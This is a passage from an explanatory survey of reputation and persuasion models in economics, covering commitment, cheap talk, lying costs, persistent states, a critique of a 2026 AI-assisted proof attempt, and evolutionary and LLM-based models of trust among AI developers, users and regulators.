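*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the commitment assumption with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she is willing to convict only if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor gets 1 from any conviction and chooses how to investigate, but must by law report the outcome in full.

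| Investigation | Share of defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0% |
| Reveals the truth | 30% |
| Points to guilt for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones | 60% |

The last investigation is the prosecutor's best. It points to guilt for 60 percent of defendants, and half of these are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. Her verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, as they would be if she acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor hasn't fooled her.

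Now suppose the prosecutor already knows who is guilty and can say anything. Economists call messages cheap talk when they can't be verified and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. The prosecutor would ask for a conviction every time, so the judge would ignore the requests and acquit everyone. The prosecutor's whole gain therefore depends on commitment.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe settings where the assumption is reasonable. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials in advance to publish them in major medical journals. Organisations may also commit "informally through reputation", but Kamenica and Gentzkow don't model how. They show that the sender can't gain more than the commitment payoff in any other communication game with the same preferences and information.

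### Earlier attempts to replace commitment

Making each defendant's guilt or innocence public after the verdict would let later judges count the prosecutor's lies, but this alone doesn't raise the prosecutor's payoff to 0.6. To lie about some innocent defendants but not others, the prosecutor must find lying and honesty equally good. A lie wins a conviction worth 1, so the resulting loss of credibility must cancel that gain. Innocent defendants then add nothing to the prosecutor's payoff, which is at most 0.3, the same as from always telling the truth.

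A 2017 draft of *Persuasion for the long run* argues that mistaken reviews lower an online seller's earnings, because customers must sometimes punish the seller even when it has been honest. If a third of the products are good, an honest seller earns 0.33 per period with accurate reviews, but 0.30 if one review in ten is wrong.

The draft's solution is a "review aggregator" that shows customers only a good or bad rating. A good rating lasts for many periods, after which the aggregator tests whether the seller lied more often than the agreed rule allows. A seller who fails gets a bad rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the seller's claims. Customers don't know when the next test is due, so they respond to the seller's average behaviour. A seller who follows the rule almost always passes and so is hardly ever punished. The seller's payoff can then come arbitrarily close to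 the commitment payoff.

The draft also describes a natural experiment with a record that shows only how often an adviser makes each recommendation. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, required brokerages to disclose the distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent, and stock prices became more responsive to recommendations, as one would expect if investors learned from the frequencies. But stock markets were falling and other rules for analysts were changing around the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the disclosure rule contributed.

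*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) keeps the full public record of messages and states but adds a commitment type. In the prosecutor example, this type asks for the conviction of every guilty defendant and a fixed share of innocent ones. If that share is 40 percent, the type obtains convictions in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 percent of cases. The record identifies the whole rule, so Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 theorem guarantees a patient prosecutor a payoff of almost 0.58 in every equilibrium. As the share rises towards 3/7, the guarantee approaches 0.6.

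Mathevet and colleagues also find that, in the sender's best equilibrium, a rational sender with a very good reputation lies at every opportunity and receivers still believe the message. If the commitment type lies about 40 percent of innocent defendants and the rational prosecutor lies about all of them, the judge can trust the message only if she is at least 95 percent sure that she faces the commitment type. A commitment type that lies more often leaves less room for extra lies. For any fixed discount factor, if the commitment type is too close to the ideal, the sender does no better than without a reputation, except at extremely high reputations. This limits the prosecutor to 0.3.

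Commitment types aren't the only source of doubt that can help. In Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, an early version of an article published in 2023, every type of sender is rational, but receivers don't know how much the sender dislikes lying. They see all past states and messages. For a patient prosecutor who doesn't mind lying at all, Pei's formula for the highest equilibrium payoff becomes

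0.3 × [1 + *c* / (0.6 + 0.4*c*)],

where *c* is the highest lying cost that the judge considers possible. This is 0.49 at *c* = 0.5 and 0.58 at *c* = 0.9, and it approaches 0.6 as *c* approaches 1, the value of a conviction. Possible costs above 1 can make things worse again. A prosecutor with such a cost wouldn't lie even to a judge who believed every word, and Pei shows that the possibility of very high costs can reduce what the other types earn.

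In *Goodwill in communication* (Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022), an expert repeatedly advises one long-lived decision maker, and states never become public. The decision maker doesn't learn how good the advice was, and the expert doesn't learn whether the decision maker followed it. Kuvalekar and colleagues conclude that without feedback the relationship can "never restore commitment". In their model, as *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* notes, repetition doesn't help a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, so the prosecutor would get 0.

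*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* reaches the opposite conclusion for such senders. A judge can allow the prosecutor to ask for convictions in 60 percent of cases and stop listening if there are more requests. The prosecutor doesn't care which defendants the judge convicts, so has no reason to depart from the best rule under commitment, and earns 0.6. The two papers define equilibrium differently. Kuvalekar and colleagues require exact equilibrium at a given discount factor, while the later paper ignores gains that become negligible as the players grow very patient, such as the gain from using up the quota early.

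*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies promises instead of reports. The patient player announces an intended action after seeing a private payoff shock and a signal of which actions will be feasible. An honest type keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic type says and does what it likes. Opponents see the current announcement and whether the player kept earlier promises. In a 2020 version of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues showed that the patient player can secure a high payoff if opponents are unsure which actions are feasible. Unlike these opponents, a judge who never learns who was guilty cannot check the prosecutor's requests against the facts.

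The other models all apply to the prosecutor, with these payoffs for a patient one:

| Model | What receivers see of the past | Prosecutor's payoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the type | Messages and states | At most 0.30 | Every |
| Mathevet and colleagues | Messages and states | Almost 0.60 | Every |
| Pei, with *c* = 0.9 | Messages and states | 0.58 | Some |
| *Persuasion for the long run* | A coarse rating | Almost 0.60 | Some |
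| Kuvalekar and colleagues | Messages | 0 | Every |
| *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* | Messages | 0.60 | Some |

A high payoff in some equilibrium shows that receivers *could* trust the sender, but cheap talk always has another equilibrium in which they ignore every message. Only Mathevet and colleagues rule out this outcome in cheap talk, by letting receivers see past states. Luo and Wolitzky obtain a guarantee for every equilibrium when receivers see only past messages, but the messages can't be entirely free.

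### Signalling

In a signalling game, the sender takes a costly action that the receiver sees and responds to. Luo and Wolitzky assume that the sender's payoff has the form

*v*(*a*, *r*) − *w*(*a*, θ),

where *a* is the sender's action, *r* the receiver's response and θ the state. The cost *w* must be strictly submodular, meaning that a higher action adds less to the cost when the state is higher. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, for example, the cost is *a*/θ, so schooling is cheaper for abler workers.

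In one example, a manufacturer's batches are good or bad with equal probability. The manufacturer sees each batch's quality and offers a long or a short warranty. Customers see the current warranty and all past ones but never learn the quality of earlier batches. A long warranty costs the manufacturer 1 on a good batch and 2 on a bad one, while a short one is free. A sale is worth 3 to the manufacturer before warranty costs. The customer gains 1 from buying a good batch and loses 2 from buying a bad one, so the customer will buy only if the batch is at least 2/3 likely to be good.

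If the game is played only once, warranties are weak evidence of a good batch, because a manufacturer with a bad batch would also spend 2 on a warranty to make a sale worth 3. In the manufacturer's best equilibrium, half of the bad batches get long warranties, customers buy two thirds of the time when they see a long warranty, and the manufacturer earns 0.5 on average.

In the repeated game, we compare three rules that each give half of all batches a long warranty. We calculate the payoffs assuming that customers buy when they see a long warranty.

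| Batches with a long warranty | Manufacturer's payoff |
|---|---|
| Good ones only | 1.00 |
| Half of all batches, at random | 0.75 |
| Bad ones only | 0.50 |

All three rules lead to the same sales, because customers respond to the warranty and can't see the quality. The rules differ only in what the warranties cost, so giving them to good batches is the cheapest rule however customers respond, and is therefore confound-defeating. Luo and Wolitzky's Proposition 8 extends their guarantee for monotone strategies to such games, under the same conditions on commitment types as before. If these hold, a patient manufacturer can count on a payoff of almost 1. The guarantee rises to almost 1.25 if customers also think the manufacturer might be a type that gives long warranties to good batches and to slightly less than half of the bad ones.

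In a single period, a long warranty on a bad batch would have to cost the manufacturer at least 3 to deter misuse. When the manufacturer has a reputation at stake, the warranty only has to cost more on a bad batch than on a good one, even if the difference is 0.01. The size of the difference doesn't matter because the public record already limits how many warranties the manufacturer gives, so the cost only has to determine which batches get them.

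*v* must also not depend on the state. If selling a bad batch were worth 2 more than selling a good one, the manufacturer would prefer to put long warranties on bad batches whenever customers trusted them. Lin and Liu's car dealer has this problem.

### A small cost of lying

In cheap talk, the message itself does not affect the sender's payoff, so rules with the same message frequencies can give the sender the same payoff. Suppose the prosecutor asks for a conviction in 60 percent of cases and the judge agrees each time. The last column subtracts 0.01 for each request to convict an innocent defendant.

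| Requests for conviction | Share of these defendants who are guilty | Payoff, free messages | Payoff, lying cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones | 50% | 0.600 | 0.5970 |
| 60% of defendants, at random | 30% | 0.600 | 0.5958 |
| 6/7 of innocent defendants and no guilty ones | 0% | 0.600 | 0.5940 |

Without the lying cost, a judge who sees the right frequency of conviction requests could still suspect that the prosecutor picks defendants at random, and she would then acquit them all. The lying cost makes a rational prosecutor who asks to convict 60 percent of defendants strictly prefer to include every guilty one.

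Luo and Wolitzky's Proposition 9 generalises this. Let the sender's payoff be

(1 − ε)*v*(*r*) − ε*w*(*m*, θ),

where *m* is the recommended action and *w* is a strictly submodular cost between 0 and 1. Take any rule for making recommendations that is monotone in the same order and meets the same conditions on commitment types. If *V* is its commitment payoff with free messages, a patient sender can count on at least

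(1 − ε)*V* − ε

in every equilibrium. To be sure that the judge strictly prefers to convict, let the commitment type lie about 42 percent of innocent defendants, just under 3/7. Then *V* is 0.594, and with ε = 0.01 the guarantee is about 0.578.

Such a small cost would achieve little in the other models. In the one-shot game, a prosecutor with a lying cost of 0.01 would still ask for a conviction every time if the judge granted such requests. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds that one-shot senders almost always exaggerate, and that some send the same top messages however strong the cost. In Pei's repeated game, the possibility of a 0.01 lying cost raises the best equilibrium payoff of a prosecutor with no lying cost only from 0.30 to 0.305. The cost there has to offset the gain from lying, whereas in Luo and Wolitzky's model it only has to break a tie, while the commitment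 type provides the reason to keep the right frequency. Luo and Wolitzky add that a small lying cost and a Stackelberg type would also secure the Stackelberg payoff in an infinitely repeated version of Morris's adviser game, where honest advice can break down completely.

Luo and Wolitzky describe the sender as having a "grain of commitment power" because it publicly agrees at the start to pay the cost. The cost depends on the state, which receivers never see, so a court or a customer couldn't impose it as a fine. Either someone who does see the state would have to enforce the payment, or the cost would have to come from the sender's conscience or the effort of making a false case look convincing. Pei cites experiments by Uri Gneezy and others in which people behaved as if lying had a psychological cost.

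As in the deterrence game, receivers must also know the direction of the preference. If the prosecutor disliked asking to convict a guilty defendant slightly more than an innocent one, perhaps because guilty defendants make threats, the ranking in the last column would reverse. The first two rules differ by only about 0.001 per case, so a real judge may find it hard to be sure of the direction.

### Which rules can be put in order

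Proposition 9 applies to rules that are monotone in *some* order of states and recommendations, even if that order has no natural meaning. One can check for such an order by listing the states in one column and the recommendations in another, then drawing a line from each state to every recommendation the rule ever makes in it. The rule is monotone in some order if and only if one can reorder the entries within each column so that no lines cross.

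Luo and Wolitzky state in Proposition 10 that this is possible if and only if the diagram contains neither a cycle nor a forbidden triple. In the simplest cycle, two states can each lead to the same two recommendations, so the lines cross in every arrangement.

In a forbidden triple, one state or recommendation has three branches. Suppose a clinic recommends treatment 1 for disease 1, treatment 2 for disease 2 and treatment 3 for disease 3, and picks one of the three at random when symptoms are unclear. The diseases and treatments are listed side by side in the same order, with lines joining each state to its possible treatments. If "unclear" is placed above disease 2, its line to treatment 3 crosses the line from disease 2 to treatment 2, and if it is placed below, its line to treatment 1 crosses that same line. Changing the order of the diseases doesn't help, because one of them is always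 in the middle. In the other kind of forbidden triple, the mirror image, three states share one recommendation and each also has a second recommendation, different for each state.

Every rule without randomness passes the test, because each state has only one line. Rules that divide an ordered list of states into intervals and randomise only at the boundaries also pass. The prosecutor's rule is an example. It always recommends convicting the guilty, and it recommends sometimes convicting and sometimes acquitting the innocent.

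Luo and Wolitzky also give an example in which the sender's best rule fails. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver wants to choose a number equal to the probability of state 1. The sender gets 1 if the receiver chooses 1/3 or 2/3 and nothing otherwise. With commitment, the sender can succeed every time by using these probabilities:

| | Recommends 1/3 | Recommends 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
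| State 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| State 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

After a recommendation of 1/3 or 2/3, the probability of state 1 equals the number recommended, so the receiver follows the advice. But both states lead to both recommendations, which is a cycle. Suppose the sender's payoff is slightly lower when it recommends a high number in a low state. A rational sender could then raise its payoff without changing the record by recommending 1/3 only in state 0 and 2/3 only in state 1. Receivers who expected this would learn the state from the message and choose 0 or 1, and the sender would get nothing.

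The sender can still do fairly well with a rule that passes the test. For example, the sender can recommend 1/3 whenever the state is 0 and half the time when the state is 1, and reveal the true state otherwise. The receiver then chooses 1/3 in three quarters of all periods, so the sender earns 0.75. No rule without a cycle does better if the receiver can choose numbers finely enough. In this example, the sender therefore loses about a quarter of the commitment payoff because receivers can't see past states.

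### Delegation and the mechanic

In Ely and Välimäki's model, a patient mechanic earns nothing in equilibrium because motorists who stay away create no new evidence. In Luo and Wolitzky's version of such delegation games, a short-run player who chooses not to delegate a decision to the expert still has to do so with probability ε. For example, a motorist who would rather avoid a garage might break down outside it. Everyone sees the short-run player's choice and, if the expert makes the decision, the expert's action, but the state stays hidden.

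The record now remains informative even if every motorist wants to stay away. Proposition 7 states that a patient expert with strictly supermodular payoffs is guaranteed the commitment payoff of any monotone strategy that gives the short-run player more than 0, the payoff from not delegating. The conditions on commitment types are the same as before.

Honest repair meets these conditions. If the mechanic swaps the repairs for one car that needs an engine and one that needs a tune-up, his payoff from the two falls from 1 + 1 to −2 − 2. Motorists can also identify the bad type by counting engine replacements. Therefore, if motorists give any positive probability to a type that always repairs honestly, a sufficiently patient mechanic earns almost 1 in every equilibrium. In the original game, an honest type had to be common enough relative to the bad one.

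A simple calculation shows how the market recovers. Suppose that every motorist initially wants to stay away. The mechanic waits for someone who has no choice and gives that car a tune-up, whatever it needs. This rules out the bad type. Assume, as in the earlier calculations for the mechanic, that motorists hire a mechanic whom they know not to be bad. If the first car always needs an engine, which is the worst case, the mechanic's average payoff is:

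| Discount factor δ | ε = 5% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Without forced visits, the payoff would be 0 in every row. A smaller ε means a longer wait, so the mechanic has to be more patient. Proposition 7 doesn't need the assumption that motorists hire any mechanic they know isn't bad. A mechanic who repairs every car honestly will eventually have a record of about half engine replacements and half tune-ups. Motorists know that a rational mechanic who replaces half the engines would lose money by replacing the wrong ones, so they expect honest repairs and come.

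Forced visits don't remove the mechanic's temptation to do a useless tune-up. Doing one instead of a needed engine replacement lowers the mechanic's payoff by 3. If the mechanic replaced the engine, then with ε = 5 percent, about twenty more motorists would come along before the next chance to disprove the suspicion, and the mechanic would lose 1 for each who stayed away. A patient mechanic would therefore give the first stranded motorist a tune-up whatever the diagnosis. Unlike in the original game, this happens only once and harms one customer, after which the mechanic can start making honest repairs.

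## Hidden states that persist over time

Luo and Wolitzky's theorem assumes that private signals are independent across periods, but many hidden facts persist from one period to the next. A neighbour who is hostile this month will probably be hostile next month, and good fishing weather can last for days. When the state persists, an action that reveals it today also changes what opponents expect tomorrow.

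### What yesterday's action reveals

Suppose that in the restaurant game, the catch is bad with probability 0.3 the day after a good catch, and good with probability 0.5 the day after a bad one. These probabilities come from an example in Kyle Mathewson's *Extending Marginal Reputation to Persistent Markovian States* (2026). In the long run, the catch is good on 0.5/(0.3 + 0.5) = 62.5 percent of days.

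If customers believe that the chef takes care only when the fish is good, they can infer yesterday's catch from yesterday's cooking. They expect good fish with probability 0.70 after a careful day and 0.50 after a careless one. If catches were independent across days, that probability would be 0.625 every day.

Now suppose a customer gains 2 from good fish cooked with care and loses 3 from any other meal, so she trusts the restaurant only if the probability of good fish cooked with care is at least 0.60. As before, a careless chef earns 2 with a customer and 0 without one. Care costs the chef 1 on a good day and, in this example, 1.5 on a bad day.

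| Situation | Chance of good fish | Customer's response | Chef's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches in runs, after a careful day | 0.70 | Trust | 1.30 |
| Catches in runs, after a careless day | 0.50 | Stay away | −0.50 |
| Independent catches, any day | 0.625 | Trust | 1.375 |

When catches come in runs, the chef earns 0.625 × 1.30 − 0.375 × 0.50 = 0.625 on average, less than half of what the same strategy earns with independent catches.

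Persistence can also help the chef. If customers needed a probability of at least 0.65, a chef with independent catches could never win their trust, because only 62.5 percent of catches are good. With runs, customers would still come after careful days, and the chef would still earn 0.625. Persistence makes no difference if the threshold is below 0.50 or above 0.70, because customers then respond the same way after either kind of day.

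Persistence can also change which strategy the chef would like to be known for. A chef who takes care every day reveals nothing about the catch, so customers keep expecting good fish with probability 0.625 and keep coming. This earns the chef 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.81. Taking care only on good days earns just 0.625, although it was the better strategy when catches were independent.

### Swaps that affect the future

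Persistence also undermines the argument about undetectable deviations. Swapping the actions assigned to two signals affects only today's payoff when states are independent, but when states persist it also changes which actions tend to follow one another.

Persistence gives observers some new evidence. A chef who takes care only on good days follows a careful day with another 70 percent of the time. A chef who takes care at random on 62.5 percent of days does so 62.5 percent of the time after a careful day too. On average, about 116 days of the first chef's record multiply the odds favoring the first chef over the second by ten. But a chef could also ignore the fish and produce the same pattern by taking care with probability 0.70 after a careful day and 0.50 after a careless one. No record of actions distinguishes this chef from the one who responds to the catch.

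The exchange can also become profitable. Suppose taking care costs the chef only 0.1 more on a bad day than on a good one, and a trusting customer is worth 1 more to the chef on a bad day, perhaps because bad fish would otherwise go to waste. The chef's payoff is still strictly supermodular in the catch and the level of care. If customers are sure that the chef takes care only on good days, they come the day after a careful meal but not after a careless one.

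If the chef takes care on one bad day instead of one good day, his payoff today falls by 0.1. The swap also moves tomorrow's trust from the day after a good catch to the day after a bad catch. Another bad catch is 20 percentage points more likely on that day, so the trust is worth 0.2 more. The swap raises the chef's total discounted payoff if δ is above one half. If catches were independent, it would never do so, because today's catch would not affect the value of tomorrow's trust.

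### A state that never changes

*Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei 2020) studies the opposite extreme, in which the long-run player privately learns a state that never changes and affects both sides' payoffs. Opponents see all past actions but not their predecessors' payoffs, so they can learn about the state only from the long-run player's actions.

In Pei's main example, a firm has high or low quality. Each period it chooses high or low effort, while a new customer decides whether to trust it. The number η, between −1 and 1, measures the extra cost of high effort for a low-quality firm compared with a high-quality one.

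| Quality and effort | Firm, if trusted | Firm, if not trusted | Customer, from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, high effort | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| High quality, low effort | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Low quality, high effort | 1 − η | −1 − η | −1 |
| Low quality, low effort | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A customer who doesn't trust the firm gets 0, so customers want to trust only a high-quality firm that works hard. To win trust, the firm has to convince them that its quality is high and that it will keep working hard. These aims conflict if customers think hard work is typical of low-quality firms.

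Pei shows that this can happen in equilibrium if η is zero or negative, even if 99 percent of firms have high quality and fewer than 1 percent are commitment types. Rational low-quality firms always work hard, while all but about 1 percent of rational high-quality firms shirk in the first period. A customer who sees hard work therefore thinks high quality is only 50 percent likely. If a firm has never shirked, later customers trust it only about half the time, so a high-quality firm's average payoff is 0. It would earn 1 if customers knew its quality and expected hard work.

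Pei's first theorem shows that this problem extends beyond the example to any game in which the opponents' best response to the commitment action depends on the state (setting aside ties). In every such game, if commitment types are rare enough, then for some payoffs of the long-run player there is an equilibrium in which a patient player gets less than the commitment payoff. In Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 model, where opponents' payoffs don't depend on a hidden state, any positive probability of the commitment type was enough to secure a patient player roughly the commitment payoff.

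Pei obtains a guarantee under a condition called monotone-supermodularity, which has three parts:

- The long-run player prefers lower actions for themselves and higher actions from opponents.
- Higher actions by either side are worth more to the long-run player in higher states.
- Opponents gain more from a higher action when the state and the long-run player's action are higher.

In the example, the condition holds if η is positive, meaning that effort costs a low-quality firm more. Pei also assumes that opponents have only two actions and would trust a type committed to the highest action.

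If customers initially think that high quality is more than 50 percent likely, a patient firm is guaranteed at least its payoff from working hard and being trusted. With η = 1/3, that payoff is 1 for a high-quality firm and 2/3 for a low-quality one. If constant effort is worthwhile for a low-quality firm, it is even more worthwhile for a high-quality one. Pei uses this to show that customers who start out optimistic never become pessimistic about a firm that has always worked hard.

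If customers start out pessimistic and commitment types are rare, a patient firm's payoff and behaviour are the same in every equilibrium. Suppose 40 percent of firms have high quality and η is again 1/3. All rational high-quality firms and about two thirds of rational low-quality firms work hard forever, and the rest never do. Customers trust the hard-working firms two thirds of the time, after discounting. A high-quality firm earns 1/3 and a low-quality firm earns 0. A small change in customers' initial beliefs, from just above to just below 50 percent, can therefore reduce a high-quality firm's payoff by at least two thirds.

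Pei suggests testing this theory on American toy companies, whose customers can judge a toy's design but not whether the supplier used lead paint. The theory predicts that a company's design effort will become more consistent over time after a safety recall makes customers pessimistic.

Luo and Wolitzky describe their results for the trust game as "roughly consistent" with Pei's. In both models the long-run player does well when payoffs are supermodular and may do badly when they are submodular. Luo and Wolitzky don't need Pei's restrictions on opponents' actions and initial beliefs, but they need independent states. In Pei's guarantee the firm becomes known for constant effort, whereas in Luo and Wolitzky's the chef becomes known for effort on the right days.

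A permanent state also makes it harder to benefit from randomising, a strategy that slightly raised the player's guaranteed payoff in the deterrence game. Pei's companion paper, *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2020), shows that a player with a permanent private state can't secure the payoff from a random strategy just by imitating a type committed to it. Even a little randomness in the commitment type's behaviour can greatly reduce the player's guaranteed payoff.

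### The February 2026 challenge

Markov states, such as the catches that come in runs, lie between these extremes. Tomorrow's state depends on the past only through today's state. On 16 February 2026, Luo offered $500 on social media to anyone who could extend the main theorem to such states in less than five hours. He said he and Wolitzky suspected this was possible but had never done it.

Kyle Mathewson of the University of Alberta posted an attempt that evening, after about four and a half hours of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One AI agent summarised the original paper and a second proposed an approach. A third divided the proof among four more agents, and another wrote up the result.

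Mathewson's first version combined today's and yesterday's states into a "lifted" state. This state has fixed long-run frequencies, so one can define a transport problem for it. The paper claimed that the original guarantee carried over unchanged to any ergodic chain, one that can get from every state to every other and has no fixed cycle.

Mathewson's *Point-by-Point Response to Author Feedback* (2026), dated the next day, quotes Luo's objections. Luo called the attempt "very nicely written nonsense upon a first skim". The "fatal flaw" was the claim that only one step of the proof used independence. Independence also prevents opponents from learning about the current state from past actions. Without it, opponents' beliefs may never settle at the long-run frequencies, and their best responses can keep changing. Luo worried that the errors were obvious to an expert on the paper but that most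 other readers might miss them.

Luo also pointed out that there may no longer be a single Stackelberg strategy, since the best way to persuade a receiver depends on what the receiver already believes. Mathewson accepted this for persuasion but not for supermodular games. Yet the restaurant game has supermodular payoffs, and taking care only on good days stopped being the best strategy when catches came in runs, which suggests that the problem is not limited to persuasion.

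Mathewson's revised paper responds to the main objection with two results. It calls a game "belief-robust" if opponents have the same best responses whichever state the last action revealed. In the two-state example, this requires a threshold below 0.50 or above 0.70. The paper claims that the original guarantee holds in belief-robust games. For other games, it proposes a corrected bound, obtained by averaging the strategy's payoffs after each possible previous state.

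The letter and the revised paper give different figures for this correction in the example with a threshold of 0.60. In the letter, the payoff falls from 0.638 to 0.547, which Mathewson reports as a 14.7 percent overestimate. In the revised paper, it falls from 0.775 to 0.569, reported as a 36.3 percent overestimate. According to the letter, the corrected bound can never exceed the original one, but according to the revised paper it can be higher or lower.

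The revised paper is right about the sign, as the restaurant game shows, but its figure of 36.3 percent is wrong. In its example, the long-run player accommodates in the good state, for a payoff of 1, and fights in the bad state, for 0.4 if the opponent cooperates and 0 otherwise. Opponents cooperate only after a good state. The corrected bound is therefore

0.625 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) + 0.375 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.70,

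and the original payoff of 0.775 is only 10.7 percent higher. The printed figure of 0.569 is impossible, because the strategy earns 0.625 even if every opponent defects.

The example is also a poor test of reputation, because a player who accommodates in both states earns 0.775 whatever opponents do, and no strategy can earn more. A rational player therefore neither loses from persistence nor gains from a reputation in this game.

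The theorem could be true despite the errors in the example, but its revised proof also has a gap. The proof relies on the claim that today's action doesn't affect the player's future payoff, because actions don't affect how the state changes. But later opponents see the action and respond to it, which is why the chef could gain by taking care on the wrong day. The paper's fallback argument is that opponents' beliefs converge to the long-run frequencies, but they need not, as the paper correctly notes in a later footnote.

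Belief-robustness removes part of the problem, since it means that opponents who are sure of the player's strategy respond the same way to either action. The proof must also deal with opponents who are not yet sure, because they may respond differently to the two actions, and how valuable their response is to the player may still depend on the current state.

Gossner's limit on prediction errors applies unchanged to persistent states because it does not rely on independence. Turning good predictions into a payoff guarantee, however, requires a new argument about which strategies a rational player would follow when states persist. No complete proof for Markov states appears to have been published, so the established guarantees cover independent states and, under Pei's conditions, states that never change.

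## Models of trust between AI developers, users and regulators

Economists built the reputation theorems around chain stores, mechanics and states. A newer group of models covers AI developers and the people who decide whether to trust them. Most use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that work for others instead of reasoning about whom they face. None of the developer models described here includes a developer who sees test results that others never see.

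### Imitation instead of inference

An evolutionary model has a population for each role, such as users or developers, and a list of strategies for each population. Players from different populations meet at random, and strategies that earn more than average spread. If the populations are very large, the share *x* of players who use a strategy changes at the rate

*x* × (*f* − *f*_avg),

where *f* is the strategy's payoff and *f*_avg is the average payoff in that population. This is the replicator equation. Suppose half of all developers are safe and safety lowers their payoff by 0.5. Safe developers then earn 0.25 less than average, so their share initially falls by 12.5 percentage points per unit of time.

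Chance also matters in small populations. A player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the peer's payoff advantage and β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. With β = 0.1, a common choice in the models below, an advantage of 0.5 raises the probability only from 50 to 51 percent. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random, and researchers calculate how much time the population spends in each state.

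Users in evolutionary models have no beliefs about a developer's type, unlike customers in Fudenberg and Levine's model, so there is no prior and no commitment type. Developers don't behave safely today to win customers tomorrow unless the payoff table already includes that benefit. Reputation theorems bound what a patient player can earn in any equilibrium, while evolutionary models describe which behaviour spreads from a given starting point, though sometimes the mix of behaviours never stabilises.

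Luo and Wolitzky's theorem requires people to use a developer's incentives to work out what prompted its actions. Imitation requires much less of people, but those who only imitate can't make this inference.

### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or stay away, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce safety rules or don't. The next table shows the payoffs when users trust, using values from the paper's simulations.

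| Developer and regulator | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe, doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe, enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe, doesn't enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

If users stay away, safety still costs the developer 0.5 and enforcement still costs the regulator 0.5, while everyone else gets 0.

A regulator always earns more by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out. Developers then save money by being unsafe, and users stop using their AI. Larger fines don't help, because no regulator imposes them. If unsafe AI were still slightly useful to its users, they would keep using it.

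Alalawi and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is a government reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, regulators do better by enforcing if more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe if more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers are safe, regulators find few violations and stop enforcing, so unsafe development returns. In a simulation where half the users started out trusting, half the developers safe and half the regulators enforcing, users came to trust fully while developers and regulators kept cycling this way. When only a tenth of each group started that way, trust never became established.

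The second remedy is for users to trust only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then earns 0 instead of 4, while one that enforces earns 3.5 even if every developer is already safe. In simulations with small populations, this led to trust, enforcement and safe development whatever the reward. Conditional trust can also emerge in a market without trust. While all regulators are lax, conditional users never adopt, so they do as well as users who always stay away. Their share can therefore grow by chance until regulators earn more by enforcing than by being lax.

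This remedy fails if enforcement costs 5, more than the 4 that regulators earn from adoption. In that case, conditional trust even reduces adoption if unsafe AI is still mildly useful. The journal version, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), also concludes that conditional trust works only if regulation isn't too expensive.

The reputation in this model is the regulator's, not the developer's. It is accurate and public by assumption, so the model doesn't explain how users would learn which regulators do their job.

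### Language models in the same roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave these payoffs to large language models and asked them to choose. Each game had a user, a developer and a regulator, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o or all by Mistral Large. Games lasted one round or ten. The players couldn't communicate, but in the ten-round games they could respond to one another's earlier choices.

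In single rounds, the two models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways:

| | Trust doesn't depend on the regulator | Trust depends on the regulator's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users mostly stay away, and regulators often enforce | More trust, safety and enforcement |
| Mistral Large | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Users stay away, developers are unsafe and regulators are lax |

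Over ten rounds with GPT-4o agents, developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large agents, trust and cooperation fell and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. In their conditional-trust game, most of these changes led both models to the outcome without trust, safety or enforcement, even though GPT-4o had mostly cooperated without an assigned personality.

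Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the stated payoffs and attitudes from their training data, perhaps including a low opinion of regulators. Whatever the cause, a result that reverses when one model replaces another is weak evidence about how people would respond to regulation. It is more useful as a warning to anyone planning to use such models to help design or enforce rules. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may play differently.

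### Media coverage

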